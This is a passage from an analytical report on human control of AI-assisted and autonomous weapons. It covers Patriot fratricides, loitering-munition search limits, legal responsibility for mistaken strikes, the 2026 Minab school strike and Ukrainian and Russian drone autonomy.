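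Giving the defending crew a veto, instead of requiring its approval to fire, shifts the risk of hesitation from the defenders to whoever is in the air. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that hesitated would have held fire, and the Tornado would probably have survived. In automatic mode, the same hesitation would have led to the aircraft's destruction. But if the object had really been an anti-radiation missile, hesitating in semi-automatic mode could have killed the defending crew.

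In the F/A-18 case, the officer could veto the attack but did not know he needed to, because he thought nothing would fire until he gave another order. By the time he could have realised his mistake, the missile was in the air, and he had seconds to work out that the target was wrong and abort.

CNA writes that an American early-warning aircraft was tracking the F/A-18 and had reported it as friendly, but Patriot did not match that report to its own track. A supervisor who had the report and the track on one screen, and training in what "ready" meant, would have had a real chance to prevent the launch. A veto can therefore be real control if the supervisor knows an attack is coming, has a source of information besides the software's classification, and has time to compare the two.

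Hawley doubts that crews can meet those conditions for long, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for the rare moment when it fails. The general who asked for his review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Machine Failing* adds that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software in 2003. It considers earlier failures more important. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

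The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). A later Army manual, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. That rule helps when the software identifies an aircraft correctly. In 2003 the software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so a crew following the manual could still have engaged it automatically.

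### A weapon sent to search an area

A loitering munition such as the Israeli-made Harpy flies to an area and circles until its sensors find a target that matches its target profile. Whoever launches it knows that profile, the search boundaries, what recent surveillance showed there and, if the testing was good, how often the software makes mistakes. While the weapon circles, families may drive into the area, the enemy may park a launcher beside a clinic, and fog may change what the sensors detect.

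A rough calculation shows what the limits achieve:

expected false targets = area searched × density of look-alike civilian objects × chance of misclassification

Suppose a weapon is searching farmland for one truck-mounted rocket launcher. The area has 3 similar-looking civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the weapon's software mistakes 5 per cent of them for launchers. These numbers are invented.

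| | 2 km² searched | 20 km² searched |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike trucks | 6 | 60 |
| Expected false targets | 0.3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one false target | 26% | 95% |
| Chance that a weapon with one warhead hits a civilian truck | 14% | 69% |

The third row assumes that the software's errors are independent. The last row also assumes that the software always recognises the launcher, and that the weapon encounters the vehicles in random order and strikes the first match.

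The same weapon with the same software is thus about five times as likely to hit a civilian truck in the larger area. The commander has not approved any individual target in either case, but her choice of boundary has changed the likely outcome, so it makes sense to call the boundary a form of control. However, a launcher that has left the smaller area will escape.

Limits on target type can matter even more. Deveraux suggests that a policy could rule out attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, or allow only distinctive targets such as tracked vehicles and air defence systems, though he thinks the second option would make the weapons much less useful. If the weapon may attack only tracked launchers, and the farmland has one look-alike digger per 10 square kilometres, searching all 20 square kilometres gives 0.1 expected false targets, a third of the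 figure for trucks in the small area. In a 2018 paper at the UN, the United States similarly argued that if a weapon is confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole area is a military objective, the attack resembles an artillery strike on it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out time, but vehicles move, so a long search of a small area can be nearly as dangerous as a quick search of a large one. If six new trucks replace the previous six every ten minutes, a weapon searching the 2 square kilometres for an hour encounters 36 trucks, and the expected number of false targets rises from 0.3 to 1.8.

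The formula also treats errors as evenly spread. The software might identify most trucks correctly but always mistake one model of milk tanker for a launcher. A valley with a dairy might then contain twenty false targets, and the next valley none. Sending more weapons would not average out these errors, because they would all run the same software. Scharre, quoted by Gizmodo, warns that many weapons of one type could fail at the same time.

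The 5 per cent figure can also change with the conditions in which the weapon is used. Brookings quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data developers use to build and check these systems. An enemy can deliberately add to this variation by disguising launchers as farm trucks or leaving decoys near houses.

Finally, the result counts objects rather than deaths, and a false target may be an empty truck or a full bus. The formula also leaves out bystanders near a real launcher, whom the commander must still consider when she judges proportionality. The formula is useful for comparing two sets of limits, but a low result does not make an attack lawful.

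### Recall and lost contact

The commander could correct some of these errors by calling the weapon back, but only if she has a working link to it and some way of learning that circumstances have changed. If the link carries an abort command but no video, she can stop the attack but, much like the officer in the F/A-18 case, sees nothing that would give her a reason to.

If the link fails, the weapon can either abort the attack or continue. Aborting is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. If the weapon continues, it relies on increasingly old information. When it takes 25 minutes to reach the area and searches for 20, its last strike may depend on what the commander knew 45 minutes earlier, compared with 20 seconds for the drone locked on to a truck.

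As Deveraux reads the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits must get new instructions or else destroy itself or return to base. This rule prevents the weapon from widening its own mission, but does not seem to require contact while it keeps to the original one. A cap on time without contact would be a compromise. In the small area, a weapon that stopped searching ten minutes after losing its link would meet about six trucks in that time, or 0.3 expected false targets. The right length for the cap depends on how quickly the area changes, so an hour might be reasonable at sea but far too long near a market.

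### For and against deciding early

The argument for delegation is strongest under a saturation attack, when an enemy fires more missiles than people can handle one by one. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, a single operator has 3 seconds for each. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts that such attacks require near-autonomous defence and that operators who supervise too closely can also cause failure. But this supports automatic fire only while the attack lasts. Restricting the automatic mode to those periods would impose the same kind of time limit that makes search weapons safer.

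A second argument is that a force that must approve every strike over a radio link cannot attack with remotely operated weapons where the enemy has jammed the link. It may use unguided artillery instead, which could endanger more civilians than a search weapon with tight limits. Which weapon would endanger more civilians depends on the place and the weapons being compared.

Supporters also point out that the last human check is often poor. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, where people made the decisions. Casualties fell after commanders moved more of the work to the planning stage, for example by studying what normal life in an area looked like. This is good evidence that early decisions can protect civilians, but weaker evidence for removing the final human check, because soldiers in Afghanistan still decided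 whether to fire.

Deveraux goes further, arguing that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to define the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control. Under that definition, even a weapon that searched a city for a month would count as controlled, and the term would no longer help distinguish good limits from bad ones. His checklist is more useful because it would require staffs to set an area, permitted targets and a limit on time without contact for each mission, and to state why the situation calls for such a weapon.

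Limits cannot deal with facts that nobody foresaw. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, argues that even a machine able to tell combatants from civilians might not be able to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, because legitimacy depends on context. Deveraux replies that forces need not use such weapons against people on foot. This restriction avoids many of the hardest judgements, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, but a launcher's crew can also surrender, and a truck of the targeted type may be carrying refugees.

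One of CNA's own examples shows the value of a late human check. In February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, after a drone crew had wrongly described the passengers as a threat. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes like those Afghan women wear. By then the attack had caused 23 civilian casualties, a serious failure of human judgement. But the pilots stopped without having been told in advance to look for coloured clothing, and a weapon searching for vehicles would have stopped for it only if someone had anticipated it before launch.

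## Who answers for an approved strike that was wrong

After the helicopter attack in Uruzgan, the American commander in Afghanistan reprimanded six officers, but no court tried anyone for the deaths. A mistaken strike can lead to a criminal trial, a claim against the state or military discipline, and each requires different proof. Software makes all three harder to pursue because some of the people who shaped the decision may never have heard of the target.

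### Guilt, state responsibility and discipline

Suppose the chief of combat operations approved the strike on the truck beside the village, and the truck turned out to belong to a farmer. The chief's criminal guilt would depend on what he knew and intended. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that attacking civilians is a war crime only if someone intentionally directed the attack at them with the required knowledge. An officer who honestly mistook the truck for a launcher had no such intent, even if he read the file carelessly.

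Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning the conscious acceptance of a serious risk, is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that it could be, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. An approver who ignored a warning on the screen therefore faces more legal risk than one who never received it.

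A commander can be guilty of a crime she ordered. She can also be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility if she knew, or should have known, that her subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them. Because this doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, it does not apply if everyone below her made an honest mistake, even if she set a pace that made careful checking impossible.

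A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty, so its responsibility can be established without proving what any one officer was thinking. If its forces do not take feasible steps to verify a target, the state breaches the duty of precaution and owes reparation, though coalition partners may dispute which of them must pay.

Militaries can also discipline people for carelessness. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a war crime. The head of Central Command said the term normally applies to intentional acts.

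People who build, test or configure software are further from the strike, and prosecutors would still have to prove what they knew and intended. A tester who concealed a fault is easier to blame than one who reported it and was overruled. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 Boyle decision also shields military contractors from some design-defect claims if they followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

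Bo gives more weight to the people who configure the software. She writes that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data, so failing to set up the platforms properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. This puts responsibility on staff who may have done their work months before the attack.

### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that weapons that learn from experience and choose their own targets would leave nobody to blame. He held that a war is just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates for that role.

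Sparrow argued that the programmers are hard to blame if they warned that the weapon might choose wrongly. The more it learns after leaving them, the less they control what it does. The commander ordered its use, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame her for a choice she could neither control nor predict. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

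The most direct reply is that the commander answers for the launch. Artillery shells also land in places nobody intended, and we still hold the officer who fired them responsible. Sparrow anticipated this comparison and answered that a shell that misses its target has not chosen a different one, as an autonomous weapon can. His answer works for errors the commander could not have foreseen, but it does not excuse a commander who sends a weapon to search 20 square kilometres of farmland when she knows it will probably hit a civilian truck.

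Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that responsibility can be shared along the chain of command and with developers, with each person answering for the part they controlled. Armies already divide responsibility this way. The weakness of this approach is that ten people may each make a mistake that seems too minor to punish, even though together the mistakes kill a family.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) questioned whether a gap in responsibility matters so much. They see the crucial issue as whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, which makes regulating its design and manufacture a public duty. On that view, a death might be nobody's fault if the weapon met a strict and fair standard, much as nobody may be to blame when a properly tested bridge fails in a freak storm. But someone still has to set the standard, and the people most at risk from the weapon will probably have no say in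 it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed "war torts", under which states would compensate victims for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. This would give states a reason to buy safer weapons, but would not satisfy those who want a culpable person punished.

Sparrow's argument does not directly cover decision support systems, because a person approves the target. There can still be a responsibility gap if knowledge is split, as it was between the developers and the officer in the case of the farmer's truck.

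### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that someone is blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

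One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening in the plant, even though its instruments were misleading.

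An officer who approves targets from a screen is in a similar position. His name is on the approval, while the people who set the detection threshold or left an old record in place are hard to identify. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer in 2003 may have made him a crumple zone, although he did give the order without examining the track.

An officer who had clear video, enough time and the power to refuse, but approved the strike without looking, can deserve blame because they could have prevented it. To distinguish this officer from one who couldn't have prevented the strike, an investigator has to find out what the officer saw and could have done.

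### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The two-storey building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Boothby cites satellite images that show the building inside the compound in 2013 and separated from it by a wall in 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, according to the Los Angeles Times.

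The newspaper reports that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. Just Security notes that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk and no other country in the war is known to operate them. Accounts of the sequence differ. Survivors told an Iranian court about three successive blasts, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. An early photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentioned two strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters because a long pause after the first hit would have given someone a chance to see children and stop the next missile.

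The United States has not confirmed a death toll. The Spanish news agency EFE gives the most detailed count in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026): 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iran's Press TV gives a higher total, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeats in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission published findings in September, which Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gives an earlier and higher estimate.

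| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| ABC Color, November | 156 | 120 |
| Press TV, in Sputnik, November | 168 | 123 |
| UN mission, in The Straits Times, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |

The UN mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two American strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*. That leaves 156 deaths at Minab, the same as EFE's total. But The Straits Times describes the 22 as killed or injured, so the match may be a coincidence.

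### What investigators have found

The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible and suggested that outdated targeting data was the cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. Prospect describes the inquiry as a "15-6 investigation", a formal military procedure that can lead to disciplinary sanctions.

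The general submitted the investigation in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. In July CNN reported that the department had put off the final phase of its review for months, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* later reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, so the deadline would have little effect for now.

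The leaks reveal more about how the data error happened than about how the strike was approved. After the analyst's 2019 remark went unheeded, staff reviewed the same building several more times without correcting its entry in the targeting database. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation described an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one.

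The UN mission, however, found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but a recent report about a commander would have given planners another reason to look at recent images of the building.

AI's role in the strike is still unclear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti (2026) reported the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

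In September, officials in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

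These statements support the conclusion that people relied too much on AI, but not that an AI model mistook the school for a naval building. The wrong classification was in the database before Maven processed it. Nobody has published evidence showing whether an algorithm or a person moved the site up the list, who approved the strike, what that person saw, or whether anyone objected at the time.

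### Who could answer for Minab

The UN mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Both statements could be true, since an attack can be reckless without being deliberately aimed at a school.

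The mission attributed that awareness to the United States, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person had it. The analyst who noticed the changes did not order the strike, and the approver may never have seen the remark. If the Minab record contained one of the warnings about outdated data that CNN reported, and the approver read the warning, the case for recklessness would be much stronger.

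State responsibility is easier to establish. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a conclusion that doesn't depend on identifying who approved the strike. Lawfare calls for investigators to consider whether the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff played a part, which would extend the inquiry to political leaders. Boothby says Iran appears to have breached its own duties by placing a school beside a military compound. That would not release the United States from its duty to check what it was attacking.

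Getting a court to enforce any of this is much harder. In November a Tehran court opened a hearing on the families' claim for damages, and the American defendants did not appear. Iran says it has also started proceedings in the United States and four European countries and may go to the International Criminal Court. Claims in European courts would have to overcome state immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 for claims over armed forces' conduct in war. American law bars most claims for damages over combat abroad. One father from Minab has joined an American lawsuit described in Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court*. The lawsuit is about whether the president could constitutionally start the war, so even a victory would not establish who was responsible for the strike on the school.

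### Records that would let an investigator judge an approval

Boothby would have the Minab inquiry ask which maps and images the planners considered, which they left out and why, and whether any doubts reached the people who decided. He insists that an inquiry judge those people on the information available to them at the time. It therefore needs to establish what each of them could see, not only what was stored in the system.

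His list does not mention AI, which requires some further records.

| Record | What it would help establish | Public evidence that forces keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The approver's screen, with the date of each image and entry | Whether the error was visible | American doctrine requires target folders and harm estimates, but these do not show what an approver opened |
| Model version, settings and inputs | Whether the software repeats the error when someone reruns it | The Pentagon has released no such record for Minab |
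| When each person opened and approved the file | Whether there was time for the required checks | Israel has published no such times for Gaza |
| Alternatives shown and detections discarded | Whether the approver had a safer choice | No military has released these for a disputed strike |
| Objections and the replies to them | Whether someone dismissed a warning | The 2019 remark survived, but in a separate system |

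The last column lists what is public, and forces may keep much more in secret. Bo notes that tools for logging AI-supported decisions already exist, including blockchain audit trails, which make later changes to a record easy to detect. Such a trail could show that nobody had altered the file, but not that the officer had read it.

Each record is easy to misread by itself. If the log for the farmer's truck shows that the approver had the file open for only 20 seconds, he may still have watched the live video for half an hour before the file arrived. If he had the file open for ten minutes, he may have spent nine of them on the telephone. The log would be much more useful if it also showed whether he replayed the video, enlarged the image or opened the old militia record.

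The software version matters because developers update models, sometimes within days. If an investigator tests the current version and it correctly labels the truck as civilian, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the officer ignored good advice. Even the right version of a language model may not reproduce the advice, since it can answer the same question differently each time. The force would have to save the answer the officer received.

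For an autonomous weapon, the important records are those made before launch, which show the permitted targets, the boundaries, the time limit and the test results the commander had seen. Wreckage cannot replace these records. Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike recovered a drone's software but not its operators' orders.

Better records could also make people less candid. An analyst who knows that a prosecutor may read her notes might stop writing down her doubts. The US Air Force deals with a similar problem after plane crashes by running a confidential safety investigation and a separate one for legal and public use. Boothby suggests pausing an inquiry if it finds that identifiable people may have committed offences, to avoid prejudicing their trials.

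Without such records, investigators depend on what people remember. The Minab investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But someone who approved many targets before the war may not remember what the screen showed for one of them, and anyone who fears punishment has a reason to remember it favourably.

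## How Ukraine divides decisions between operators and machines

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that in all its AI-supported weapons, algorithms may navigate, recognise objects and steer a drone into its target, but a person makes the final decision about what to attack. *Розумна зброя* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Інше ТВ, reports that the ministry repeated this assurance in August 2026. The ministry counted more than 70 types of system with AI or machine vision in use against Russian targets, and it wants every drone at the front to have both. The assurance describes some of these systems well. For others it is true only if choosing a stretch of road counts as choosing a target, and one reported test, if it happened as described, violated it.

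### Delta and Avengers

Delta is the Ukrainian forces' shared battlefield data system, and its AI platform, Avengers, detects Russian equipment for people to validate. РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу* reports the ministry's estimate that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photographs and video. That estimate covers only detection. People still decide what a detected object is and whether to attack it, and Ukrainian officials quoted in The Cipher Brief describe Avengers as a filter for human judgement, not a replacement for it.

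Filtering by software is safest when the person checking the results has a better view than the software had. Ukrainian drone operators often do, because they can fly closer to whatever the software has marked. But the software also marks things the operator cannot make out. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, quotes a soldier who was delighted that AI could spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the operator might not see it at all. The operator validates that detection if she flies closer and looks, but not if she passes the coordinates straight to an artillery battery.

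Ukraine also uses Delta to count its results. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of the military that specialises in drones, flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026, or about 4,800 a day, and hit 188,145 targets. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, told reporters that Delta had verified the data, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). In April Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in 24 Канал's *Федоров розкрив, як ШІ вже воює на фронті* that AI in Delta also looks for patterns in the data and predicts what Russian forces will do next. One system can therefore influence where drones search, what they attack and what counts as a success. Brovdi's totals don't include a count of strikes on the wrong object, so they don't show how well the validation works at this tempo.

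### Terminal guidance under jamming

Most of the autonomy in Ukrainian attack drones is terminal guidance. An operator picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on course if Russian jamming cuts the link.

Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment says his unit's drones can lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last few metres. The unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator, he says in 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. The Ukrainian arms makers' council likewise says that a commander or operator decides whether to fire in most combat systems, according to РБК-Україна's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація*.

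A rough calculation shows why jamming makes this technology attractive. Suppose a force sends 100 drones costing $400 each against vehicles, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them in the last few hundred metres. If those 60 crash and pilots hit with 70 per cent of the rest, the force gets 28 hits at about $1,430 each. If the force adds a $100 guidance module to every drone, and the modules steer 60 per cent of the jammed drones into their targets, it gets 64 hits at about $780 each. The $400 is The Cipher Brief's estimate for the cheapest attack drones, and the other figures are invented.

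Published hit rates are weak evidence of how much terminal guidance helps. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates "as high as 95%" for interceptor drones with AI assistance. That figure is a best case and covers attacks on other drones. The Unmanned Systems Forces hit 43 targets per 100 strike missions, but several drones may attack one target, one drone may hit several, and the total includes drones with and without terminal guidance.

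Over longer distances, the operator's choice becomes less specific. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself. In long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, according to the same article, a drone can carry a database of images of tanks, armoured vehicles and specialised transport and compare them with its camera footage. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* cites a Bloomberg report that Ukrainian AI drones can hit command posts and depots up to 150 kilometres behind the front.

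On such flights, either people or software can select the target. If planners find a depot on a satellite image and the drone uses that image to recognize the depot when it arrives, people have selected the target and the software only guides the weapon. If planners know that military trucks use a certain road and the drone strikes the first vehicle that resembles a picture in its database, the software has selected the target. The same drone could fly both missions with the same program. Fedorov said in April that a drone can strike by itself once a target has been found, which could describe either mission because he did not specify whether a person or the software finds the target.

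Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, believes that a person should make the final decision. Her company uses AI to compare the view from a weapon with a map and correct the weapon's course at the end of its flight. She told UNN that Fire Point uses both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements. Human-on-the-loop control depends on a working link, which jamming cuts. If a supervised drone loses contact and keeps searching for targets, it becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon.

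### Interceptors and turrets

The Octopus interceptor is the clearest reported case of a Ukrainian weapon that attacks without individual approval. The Cipher Brief reports that it can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept, under rules of engagement that people set beforehand. That makes it an autonomous weapon system with, at best, a human on the loop.

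This seems to conflict with other accounts. UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The interceptor that the ministry described in June 2026 also waits for an operator's command. Octopus may be able to attack on its own while its crews still confirm each target, or the ministry may have made an exception for it. The Cipher Brief's article is an opinion piece that covers both current practice and what should happen, and it does not describe a specific engagement, so its claim about Octopus is better evidence of what the weapon can do than of how crews use it.

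Another project shows the case for letting it attack alone. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step. If one operator took 5 seconds to confirm each of 64 targets, the whole task would take more than 5 minutes. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 16 kilometres in that time. Four operators would finish in 80 seconds, while the drone covered 4 kilometres. More operators would therefore solve much of the problem, if Ukraine could spare them.

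Mistakes also do less harm here than in strikes on the ground, since the intended target has nobody on board. If an interceptor hits a Ukrainian drone by mistake, Ukraine loses two machines. The danger is to crewed aircraft that fly low near the same routes, such as helicopters, and to whatever the wreckage lands on. A crew could reduce the risk to aircraft by switching to individual approval whenever friendly aircraft are in the area.

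Armed turrets raise harder questions, because their targets are people. Fedorov spoke in April of static turrets and ground robots with elements of AI that can hold a position and identify targets by themselves, but he did not say that they open fire by themselves. Operators remotely controlled the armed robots that held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. Human control over firing matters to soldiers who try to surrender, because a program that recognises people may not recognise surrender.

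### The test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in a test with no human involvement after launch, according to a report published on 10 June 2026. The source was Kokhanovskyy, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

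By Kokhanovskyy's account, people decided in advance to send ten quadcopters and chose the section of front to search. The drones flew three to five kilometres to it in roughly ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their software recognised. From then on, nobody could see their video or recall them. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he described as a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

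People's safety depended almost entirely on the choice of boundary. Because the software had permission to attack anything it recognised, it could attack a Ukrainian patrol that had strayed into the area, a wounded man or a resident who had refused to leave.

There is little evidence that the test happened. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and news reports of the test, including Шподарева's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026), rely on what he told New Scientist. Nobody has published footage of the attack. The people who inspected the area afterwards inferred the cause from what they found, but artillery and piloted drones also kill people on the front line, and nobody can tell from a body which weapon was responsible. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Polozhukhno, who spoke to New Scientist about his own unit's practice, was not involved in the test.

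UNITED24 Media wrote on 19 August that statements by Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker, were the only evidence. A few days later, The New York Times published an interview with Fedorov, a former defence minister, that may have added to it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises him as saying that Ukraine had recently tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The same sentence mentions the soldiers killed in 2024, but it is unclear whether that part also comes from Fedorov. If it does, he has corroborated Kokhanovskyy's account.

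The Crimean tests are in some ways the more important disclosure. Fedorov, the minister in charge for the first half of 2026, was in a position to know about them, and he described recent attacks on real targets, whereas Kokhanovskyy described a single experiment from two years earlier. A fuel store is a more suitable target for such a weapon than soldiers moving around a battlefield, because it doesn't move and planners can study its surroundings before launch, though the drone must still reach the right fuel tanks.

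The effectiveness of the Bakhmut drones is also unknown. Ten drones reportedly killed about two people and destroyed one truck, and InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) points out that nobody has compared this with what pilots would have achieved. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, since Ukraine did not repeat it. Kokhanovskyy says instead that the ministry's ban prevented wider use.

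### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left the kind of evidence that is missing at Bakhmut. It was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft, flying in a group of about six. Investigators examined the wreckage and also had intact drones from earlier attacks. They could read the contents of the small Nvidia computers on board because the data was not encrypted.

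| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for remote control, and no radio traffic from the group | Nobody steered the drones in flight | They could have followed a route to a point set before launch |
| Images of the terrain on the computer | The drone navigated by camera | A missile can do this after people choose its exact target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to recognise and attack, including propane tanks | The software could pick out an object by itself | Whether the operators already had those tanks in mind |
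| Nvidia's confirmation that photographs showed its Jetson Orin module | The drones carried hardware able to run such software | Who wrote the software, and how reliable it was |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the point about the antennas, and treats the code as what distinguishes this drone from one that flies a fixed route. The code is strong evidence that the final selection took place on board, but weaker evidence about the operators, who had sent the drone to a particular petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That fits the code, although they had also selected an address. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* is inconsistent on this point, stating in one paragraph that the drone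 chose its final target and in another that a human operator had picked it.

Most of the forensic claims come from Ukrainian officers and experts, who have an interest in the conclusion. But New York Times journalists saw two unexploded drones themselves, and Nvidia had no obvious reason to confirm an embarrassing fact. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this was so only if the findings are right.

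The three deaths did not result directly from the software's choice of target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached the propane tanks. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A person watching the video might have seen the wall or the people sheltering below it. But a piloted drone can also hit a wall, and one that had reached the tanks might have killed more people. Russian operators made the gravest human decision before launch, when they chose to send an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city.

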